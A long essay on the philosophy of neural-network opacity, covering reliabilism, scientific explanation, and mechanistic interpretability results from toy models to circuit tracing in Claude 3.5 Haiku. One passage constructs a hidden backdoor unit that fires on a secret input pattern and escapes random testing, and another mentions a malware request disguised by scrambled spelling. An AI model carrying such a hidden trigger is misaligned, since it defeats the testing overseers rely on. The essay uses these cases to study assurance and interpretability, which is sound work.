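Late in his career, Humphreys raised a different objection, which Durán (2025) reports in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. Humphreys argued that one sufficiently bad error can destroy the case for trusting an algorithm even if it barely changes the success rate. For example, a face recognition system with a perfect record might then place an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Durán replies that such errors happen when one of the indicators of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing.

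The failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch, fits this diagnosis. Its guidance software included a module from Ariane 4 that converted the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 produced a larger number, which Ariane 4 had never done. Durán says that formally verifying the module would have revealed the problem. But this defence of reliabilism requires engineers to examine the program's internals to find out how it stores a number, and without that knowledge the module's excellent record on Ariane 4 could not show that it would work on Ariane 5.

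Durán's 2026 chapter appeared in *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, which Durán edited with Giorgia Pozzi. Ramón Alvarado contributed a critique of reliabilism to the same volume. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three challenges. The first is that an artefact's reliability depends on features of the artefact itself, as the Ariane module illustrates. The second is how the indicators support the result, since a team's expertise does not obviously make a particular output of its network likely to be true. The third is opacity about errors, because people who do not know why a network failed will have trouble telling which of its other results have the same fault.

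### Using a network without trusting it

Duede argues that opacity matters when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, but not when they treat it as a hint and establish the finding in some other way, because then nobody has to trust the output.

One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. A knot has geometric properties, such as the volume of the space around it, and algebraic ones, such as a whole number called its signature. Mathematicians thought the two kinds might be connected but did not know how. In 2021 Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured how strongly each input affected the network's error and found that three inputs mattered most. From these the mathematicians constructed a new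 quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. Counterexamples refuted the first guess, but they proved a corrected version. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K (one whose surrounding space has a certain kind of curved geometry),

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj is small when the surrounding space is tightly pinched somewhere. So twice the signature is close to the slope unless the volume is large or the space is pinched.

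The proof does not mention the network, and the theorem would still be true if the network's success had been a fluke. One could object that measuring the effect of each input was already a step towards making the network transparent. Duede answers that the mathematicians knew what the inputs meant all along, and could have found the important ones more slowly by trying different combinations. This seems right, but it only helps people who can check the conclusion independently, as mathematicians can with a proof. A doctor who has to act today on a predicted diagnosis may have no such check.

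### Explaining something in the world

A scientist may also want to use a network to explain something, such as why certain patients develop a disease. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that a scientist can explain one thing with another that they do not understand. Its simplest example is a program that computes factorials. One version calculates 4! by setting up all the multiplications first, as 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)), while another keeps a running product of 1, 2, 6 and 24. A climate scientist whose model uses factorials can explain the weather without knowing which version it contains.

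Sullivan then considers Schelling's model, which showed in 1971 that individual preferences could produce segregation, but not that they had done so in any real city. About twenty years later, the geographer William Clark found limited evidence that preferences influence where people move. The model could then help explain actual segregation, although nobody had learned anything new about its program. Sullivan calls a shortage of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what people can understand with a model much more than opacity does.

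To show that this holds for deep learning, she compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. The first identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong. The second, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people, and its designers tested it on 76,214 patients and 78 conditions. It predicted schizophrenia well but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, so its link to the causes of disease is weaker. The third network guessed people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was gay 91% of the time. Its designers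 took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but other evidence counts against the theory, and the link is very weak.

The third case does not separate the link from opacity as neatly as Sullivan needs. Sullivan notes in a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, that the designers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and found that the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle. Hormones before birth do not explain a hairstyle, so part of the evidence about the link came from investigating the network. Sullivan now describes an internal problem as well as an external one. Researchers also need evidence that the patterns they extract from a network are the ones it uses, and they need more of it when a mistake would do more harm. Even in the earlier paper, Sullivan did not say that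 people could understand the world with a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs.

A more basic objection to Sullivan starts from Boge's view that a network's weights have no particular meaning, and concludes that citing them explains nothing about the target. As stated, this conclusion doesn't follow, because weights that mean nothing individually might together carry out a calculation that describes the target.

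Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, gives a more careful version. Weyn and colleagues trained networks in 2021 to predict the weather from earlier weather, with almost no meteorology built in, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Beisbart restates such a prediction as an argument:

1. The input describes the weather correctly.
2. The later weather depends on the earlier weather in the way the network's function specifies.
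3. So the output describes the later weather correctly.

Even if both premises are true, neither contains anything recognisable as a law, a cause or a mechanism. The second premise might break down into statements of laws, causes or mechanisms, in which case the network would contain an explanation. But people who have only trained and run the network cannot tell whether it does, so they cannot state the explanation or reason with it. A conventional weather simulation is different because its programmers put the equations of fluid flow into it.

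Researchers have occasionally found an explanation in a network. Lemos and colleagues trained one on the movements of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. However, they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

A higher-level description is again missing, in this case of what the network does with its information about the target. Reducing link uncertainty doesn't necessarily provide one, since there can be excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations correctly and no sign that it contains an explanation. Following all the steps doesn't either. Beisbart adds that the problem is not opacity in Humphreys's sense, because a simulation can have far too many steps to follow and still contain well-known laws. The elements relevant to explanation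 may therefore be few, and they are the network's counterparts of turbulence and temperature rather than of molecules.

People can sometimes get part of an explanation without such a description. Knüsel and Baumberger discuss a machine learning model of the global temperature that reproduced the observed warming only when human influences were included. Comparing the runs with and without these influences points to a cause, and doesn't require examining the model's parameters. Beisbart accepts this method but notes that it works only if no other cause changes along with the one under study, which researchers have to know already. The method also doesn't show how the cause produces its effect.

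### Answering a particular person's question

In Zednik's framework, which elements are relevant depends on who is asking and whether they ask what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, or where in the system something happens. Zednik maps these questions onto Marr's three levels. "What" and "why" concern the goal of the computation, "how" concerns the algorithm, and "where" concerns the implementation.

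The exclusive-or network can illustrate all four if it controls a staircase light with a switch at each end of the stairs. The light should be on when exactly one switch is up, so that flipping either switch always turns it on or off.

| Question | Answer for the staircase light | Somebody who might ask |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | It turns the light on for two of the four switch settings | a tenant |
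| Why is the light on? | Exactly one switch is up, and people need to control the light from both ends | a visitor |
| How does it work that out? | It counts the switches that are up and takes away two if both are | a programmer |
| Where does it detect that both are up? | In the hidden unit h2 | an engineer replacing a faulty part |

The visitor can know everything relevant to the second question without having heard of hidden units. By the same reasoning, a bank's network might be transparent to a rejected applicant but opaque to the person who has to repair it.

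This suits the way people ask for explanations, but the person asking can't always judge the answer. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision. That may be true but leave out that a different postcode would also have changed it. The applicant might be satisfied only because of this omission. Somebody has to check that the short answer is correct and not misleading, and that person needs to know more about the network than the applicant does.

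### Assurance about every input

The claim that a system has no unwanted behaviour is a claim about every input it could receive. Explanations of single outputs are poor evidence for it, because each covers only one input or a small region around it. Track records are not much better. If a system passes N independent tests without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. After a million successes, the rate could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service that answered a billion questions a day. This calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones and that nobody is searching for inputs that make the system fail.

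A made-up example shows how much someone can miss by relying on both kinds of evidence. A network reads 100 zeros and ones and works perfectly, except that someone has added a hidden unit that makes it misbehave on one secret pattern. If the pattern contains k ones, the extra unit has a weight of 1 on each of those k inputs, a weight of −1 on all the others, and a bias of 1 − k. Its activation is 1 for the secret pattern and 0 for every other input. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs, so a million random tests have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of finding the pattern. An explanation of the output for any other input would correctly attribute no effect to the extra unit. Yet a person who looked at the unit's weights could write down the secret pattern immediately.

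This unit is irrelevant to someone who wants to trust or explain an ordinary result, but it is the most important element in the network for someone who wants assurance. Real networks usually spread a behaviour across many units, so the weights would seldom reveal it so easily. Explaining most of what a language model does would be a great achievement, but the unexplained part could contain the behaviour the engineer is worried about.

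Reliabilism is not designed for this aim. Durán writes that it does not provide "absolute assurances", and engineers cannot test every path through a large program.

But assurance does not always require checking each case. Durán and Formanek observe that mathematicians prove statements about all the natural numbers without checking each one. An engineer can do the same for a small network. Suppose she needs to know that the output of the exclusive-or network stays between 0 and 1 when each input can be any number from 0 to 1. Let s be the sum of the inputs, which lies between 0 and 2. If s is at most 1, the output is s, and otherwise it is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s. The output therefore stays between 0 and 1 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs. Assurance requires knowing what the parts do over the whole range of inputs, but it does not require following every run.

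### Whether a shorter list refutes the claim

The definition of essential opacity can include the aim explicitly. If R(a) is the set of elements relevant to aim a, a process is essentially opaque to X for that aim when

¬◇∃t ∀e ∈ R(a) K(X, e, t)

The more elements R(a) contains, the more easily a network counts as opaque. This happens most easily when the aim is assurance, because R(a) then includes parts that affect only the rarest inputs, and not knowing one of them is enough. It happens least easily when the aim is trust within a well-tested range, because most of the evidence for that lies outside the network. Explanation falls in between. People lack the higher-level descriptions they need for many networks, but one good description could change that for the network it describes. When somebody wants to answer a particular question, how easily the network counts as opaque depends on the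 question.

If trust needed no knowledge of the computation, R(a) would be empty, and a network would count as transparent for that aim even to a person who knew nothing about it. Reliabilists don't claim such transparency. Durán and Formanek accept that most scientific computations are essentially opaque to people, and propose a "peaceful coexistence" between opacity and knowledge. Sullivan also accepts that her three networks are opaque. Their arguments, if sound, refute the inference from "nobody can know the steps" to "nobody can justify or learn anything from the result". The arguments don't address the premise, so they don't refute opacity itself.

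A shorter list of elements that have to be known can refute a claim of opacity if the aim stays the same. If a philosopher says that nobody could ever explain why a network gives its answers, but the explanation needs only a few higher-level facts, then anyone who discovers those facts has shown that the philosopher was wrong about that network. The billions of multiplications that remain unchecked are irrelevant to that aim. However, the discovery would not show that the network is free of secret patterns like the one in the 100-input example, because assurance requires knowing more elements.

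## Small networks whose algorithms have been recovered

The clearest explanations of trained networks are of very small ones that perform exact mathematical tasks. In a few cases, researchers have worked out the algorithm that training produced and checked their account by altering the network. If people can fully explain even one network whose weights came from training, training alone does not make a network unknowable. The exclusive-or network cannot show this, because Jurafsky and Martin chose its weights themselves.

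### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied networks that add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Clocks add modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The main network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113) and had to generalize to the rest. It was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but with a single layer, 512 hidden units and about 226,000 weights.

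The algorithm they found turns addition into rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The network represents a as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. It combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). This adds the angles.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), adds up the scores for several frequencies, and picks the answer with the highest total.

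The main network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If a = 100 and b = 50, the sum is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. For c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the score at each frequency k is cos(2πk), which is 1 because k is a whole number. For any other c, a + b − c is not a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, k(a + b − c) is not a multiple of 113 either, so the angle is not a whole number of turns and the cosine is below 1.

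| Possible answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

The last row shows why one frequency is not enough in practice. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores almost as high as the right one, so a little noise could reverse their order. The other frequencies separate them. (The table counts all five equally, which a trained network need not do.)

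Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to test whether it uses the waves they had found. When they replaced the activations of 433 hidden units with simple trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy did not change. They then deleted every frequency except the five from the network's output scores, and the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the other frequencies were noise. Finally, they removed only ten directions from the hidden activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

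The explanation also clarified grokking, the sudden and delayed improvement on new examples, which happened in this network after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured the five frequencies throughout training and found that the trigonometric mechanism grew gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers. In Boge's terms, knowing what the network had learned made how it learned less opaque.

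### A second algorithm for the same sum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that other networks reach the same answers with a different algorithm. The paper calls this new algorithm the Pizza and the one described earlier the Clock. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the Pizza takes the point halfway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles.

An ordinary clock face shows how this can work. The point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the point halfway between 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both halfway points lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so finding the line gives the sum. The method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 5 and 11 (which sum to 4) or 1 and 7 (which sum to 8), because their halfway point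 is the centre, where all the lines cross.

This weakness helps tell the algorithms apart. The score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59 and found both patterns. In a network without a working attention mechanism (the part of a transformer that controls how information moves between positions in the input), the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Increasing the role of attention switched networks from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly. The Pizza networks compensated for this weakness by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

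Clock and Pizza networks can both be perfectly accurate, so no one could have told them apart by accuracy alone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps. The Clock explanation would reproduce a Pizza network's outputs but would not match its internal steps.

These two algorithms also do not cover every network. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed a strict test for circular representations, as did 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract description that is meant to cover the different solutions. It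 notes that earlier work had found that simple one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while transformers used far fewer.

### Three accounts of the same networks

Modular addition forms a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. A network trained on S₅ receives two reorderings and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

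Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general algorithm for all such tasks. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, the network stores matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. To compare the product with each possible answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes the answer and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when the answer is correct, because the two matrices then cancel out. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

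Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Apart from one very simple case, they found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, the hidden units kept track of simpler facts. A typical unit receives one number from each input, and the two numbers cancel when the combined reordering moves, say, the first object to the fifth place. There are 25 such combinations of object and place, and together they identify any reordering. (The set of all reorderings that agree on a fact like this is a coset.)

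They supported this account with interventions on 128 networks. In one, they replaced the function that turns negative numbers into zero with one that makes them positive. If the units detect cancellation, this should lower the loss, because a unit would then respond whenever its two numbers failed to cancel, whatever the sign of their sum. The loss did fall sharply, which the matrix account does not predict. Still, Stander and colleagues concluded from the disagreement that even for such a simple task, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

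Their caution was justified, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) got similar results when they performed the same interventions on a network to which the coset account could not apply. Their paper, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argues that each earlier account correctly described a property of individual hidden units, but that neither explained how the units work together. In their account, a typical S₅ network has learned five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, which the reorderings swap around. A complete circuit has 25 hidden units, one for every pair of points.

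This explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open. The less common representation needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 hidden units.

Wu and colleagues also addressed a gap in the matrix account. Each hidden unit can only add its inputs and set negative totals to zero, and Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how such units could carry out a multiplication. For modular addition, Wu and colleagues credit the explanation to Yip and colleagues (2024), who found that the hidden units together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

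### Proof as a test of understanding

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a test of such explanations that does not depend on whether they seem convincing. Someone who understands a network should be able to use that understanding to prove how accurate it is with less work than trying every input. Gross and colleagues applied 102 proof strategies to 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees of accuracy.

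Wu and colleagues used this test on S₅, where there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their method builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of the task's symmetry, one calculation gives the right answer's lead in the idealised network for every input. The method then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof does not guarantee that the real network is right on that input.

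They trained 100 networks and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each.

| Method | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2.20 seconds | exact accuracy, 100% on average |
| Proof from the coset account | not reported here, since it guaranteed nothing | 0% for every network |
| Proof from Wu and colleagues' account | 0.75 seconds | at least 95% for 45 networks, and 0% for about half |

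Saving a second and a half has no practical use, but the proof's advantage grows with the size of the group. If the group were six times as large and the network had the same number of hidden units, trying every input would take about 216 times as long and the proof about 36 times as long.

When Wu and colleagues examined the networks for which the proof guaranteed nothing, they found that many did not fit their explanation. In some, the circuit lacked units for certain pairs of points. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier accounts described, so without the proofs, their explanation might have seemed to cover all of them. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because whoever turned the explanation into a proof may have overestimated the possible errors. The coset account still describes something real about the hidden units.

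### What a counterexample can refute

These results support a short argument:

1. Training produced the algorithms in these networks, and nobody wrote them.
2. People now know the algorithms.
3. So being trained does not make a network essentially opaque to people.

The argument is valid, because whatever people know must be possible for them to know. One network is enough, since the claim it refutes is about all trained networks. The people who recovered the algorithms used computers, so the argument counts against the claim that humans cannot have such knowledge whatever help they have, and against the stronger claim that no reasoner can have it. It does not show that someone could have recovered the algorithms with pencil and paper.

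The conclusion is also modest, since few philosophers have said that training alone makes a network unknowable. But training is often given as one reason for calling networks opaque, and this argument shows that anyone who thinks large networks are unknowable must rely on some property other than training.

One could challenge the second premise because researchers had announced complete explanations before and then revised them, so the current ones may fail too. The revisions differ in kind, however. Zhong and colleagues showed that the Clock account did not apply to some other networks, but did not refute it for the networks that Nanda and colleagues had studied. For S₅, the accounts conflicted about the same kind of network, and at least one group was mistaken about how much it knew.

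Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue against assuming that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. This makes the revisions less troubling, because a newer description need not make an older one false. But it does not settle whether the hidden units multiply matrices, because that dispute is about what the network does, not which level of description is most useful.

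The proofs are a better answer because a guarantee of 95% accuracy holds whatever anyone later discovers about the network. An explanation that was wrong about most of the calculation would be unlikely to yield such a guarantee, though the guarantee does not prove that every detail is right. The second premise is therefore well supported for the 45 networks, but doubtful for the many that the explanation did not fit. That is enough for the argument, though it also shows how easily researchers can overestimate what they know.

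### Recognising the mathematics

A different worry is that researchers could find these algorithms only because they already knew the relevant mathematics. Fourier analysis is about two centuries old, and mathematicians have studied groups of reorderings for nearly as long. Boge made a similar point about physicists who tested networks on problems they already understood. Stander and colleagues acknowledge that they could examine every possible input and had many mathematical tools available, advantages that people studying real-world models lack.

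Researchers already knew the mathematics these networks used, but they had to discover how the networks combined it into algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues were not aware of any earlier description of the algorithm they recovered, and nobody had described the Pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues found it in a network.

How interpretable a network appears can depend on the analysis used. Networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the wrong kind of Fourier analysis. The network turns multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, the second and third powers, one adds the exponents and gets the fifth power,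 which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. With the Fourier analysis suited to multiplication, a few frequencies were enough to describe the network, as with addition.

This example supports both sides. A network that looked hard to interpret had a simple algorithm, so failing to find one in another network is weak evidence that none exists. But someone had to know about this use of exponents to look for it.

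For group tasks, researchers can now use the mathematics to make predictions. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) calculated from the task alone, before training, which part of the available space an S₅ network would use to represent its inputs. That part has 16 of the space's 120 dimensions, and there were two equally good candidates for it. When they confined a network to it from the start, the median number of training steps needed to handle new inputs fell from 64,050 to 150. When they kept networks out of it, accuracy stopped at a limit they had calculated in advance. This is an exception to the claim in *The Opacity of Descent* that people cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find.

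There is no comparable mathematics for detecting sarcasm in film reviews, and a network that does this might rely on regularities that nobody has a concept for. This limits how far the results generalise, but the argument needs only one trained network that people understand.

### Size, and networks trained to be readable

Size is the most serious obstacle to extending these results. Nanda and colleagues' network had about 226,000 weights and performed only modular addition, yet analyzing it still took a great deal of manual work. A large language model has hundreds of thousands of times as many weights and handles a very wide range of tasks. Søgaard holds that networks are opaque to someone who inspects them because of their size, and the modular addition results are consistent with his view. They are also compatible with the theorems on the difficulty of finding circuits, since those theorems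 concern the worst cases.

One response is to train larger networks to be easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each hidden unit then had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading one concept over many units.

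They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze the rest of the model at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark, single or double, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, attention uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

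A circuit that counts brackets in nested lists measures their depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. On Beisbart's account, understanding includes being able to work out what would happen in such a case.

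*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) continues this work at the level of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but, for a fixed total number of weights, worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect them to match the most capable systems. Gao and colleagues have also explained only parts of these models. They examined three circuits by hand, taking roughly a day on each, and found one only partly interpretable.

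They also raise the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Results from small networks cannot rule this out, because researchers have fully succeeded only on tasks whose solutions fit on a page.

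## Partial explanations of large models

Researchers have not explained any commercial language model as completely as they have explained the networks that add modulo 113. Their partial explanations cover how a model answers a particular question or what its individual parts do. Those who believe in essential opacity can cite what these explanations leave out, and sceptics can reply that the work is unfinished. Settling the disagreement requires knowing why the gaps exist.

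### Tracing one answer through a model

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a language model gets from one prompt to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps behind one output.

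1. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's hidden units, layer by layer. The training penalises activity, so only a few of the second network's units are active at once. These units are the features. The version for Haiku has 30 million of them, and about 235 are active for an average token. With these features in place of its own hidden units, the model becomes the "replacement model".
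2. They read the passages of text that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Texas".
3. For the prompt under study, they calculate how far the features' output falls short of the original and add the difference back as an error term. If a hidden layer contributes 5.0 at some point and the features contribute 4.2, the error term is 0.8. They also copy the original model's attention patterns instead of explaining them.
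4. They calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
5. They prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained. They then group related features by hand.
6. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether the rest of the model changes as the graph predicts.

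The last step matters most as evidence. The error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives the same output as the original for that prompt, so the match does not show that the features are the right ones. Without error terms and copied attention, the replacement does much worse. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a smaller, 18-layer model on prompts that it answered correctly but without great confidence, the best replacement chose the same next token for 50% of them.

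### Dallas, Texas, Austin

One of the prompts is an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin, or it might have used a memorised association between the two cities.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

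Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capital of another state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

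The last result is hard to explain unless the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state. It also meets part of Beisbart's standard for understanding, since the researchers could predict the effect of a change before making it. They chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they are less likely to have fitted the explanation to the results. However, they usually tried the intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the size of an effect is weaker evidence than its direction.

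The two-step story simplifies the graph, which itself simplifies the model. One of the "Texas" features responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question. Another feature, late in the network, makes "Austin" less likely when the model is about to produce it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but do not know.

### Why three quarters of the prompts resist

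Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though the estimate is rough and subjective. They chose their published cases from these successes, and even in those cases they think they have captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Some of the failures come from choices in the method. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, their graphs cannot explain why the model attends to one word and not another. When asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answers B. The graph attributes this to a feature that marks the correct option, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In a simpler case, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model supplies "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier.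 Researchers had already explained that small models do this by attending to the word that followed the previous "Aunt", and Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method is a step backwards here. Because an older method had filled this gap, at least for small models, the gap is poor evidence that anything about the model is unknowable.

The graphs also show only active features, although a feature's inactivity may be what matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which seem to be active by default and suppressed by familiar names. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but they had to suspect that something was missing before they could look for it.

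The error terms are more troubling, because nobody can interpret them. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused. Almost every node for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace what had prompted the refusal. In one sample graph from the 18-layer model, paths that began in error terms accounted for about 39% of the influence on the output. Replacement models with more features leave smaller errors, but the improvement slows as the models grow. With enough features, the errors might shrink towards zero, or this kind of tool might always leave some error.

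Of these difficulties, complexity most resembles a philosopher's argument. Lindsey and colleagues call it their most consistent finding and say that describing the mechanisms faithfully apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This supports the argument from length, but some of the size may come from the tool. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. The replacement model had divided the job among many narrower features, and larger replacement models divide jobs more finely. A graph with forty features for "during" may therefore describe a network whose own mechanism is much simpler.

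### Doing without the replacement model

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the replacement model might be unnecessary. Researchers use a replacement model because a single neuron (another word for a hidden unit) often seems to respond to unrelated things. The Goodfire team instead studied the neurons themselves in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model from China.

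Researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a language model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of what the neurons contribute comes from a small number of strong activations. The researchers then used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, because random text is seldom related to a neuron's subject, such as Colorado.

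A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with guesses based on its description. The guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. So the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what these neurons do when strongly active.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that networks were never as tangled as researchers thought. The usual explanation of the tangle was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. The original example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1, and Cammarata now says that they misread it. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with ordinary changes to the design but the same size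 and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

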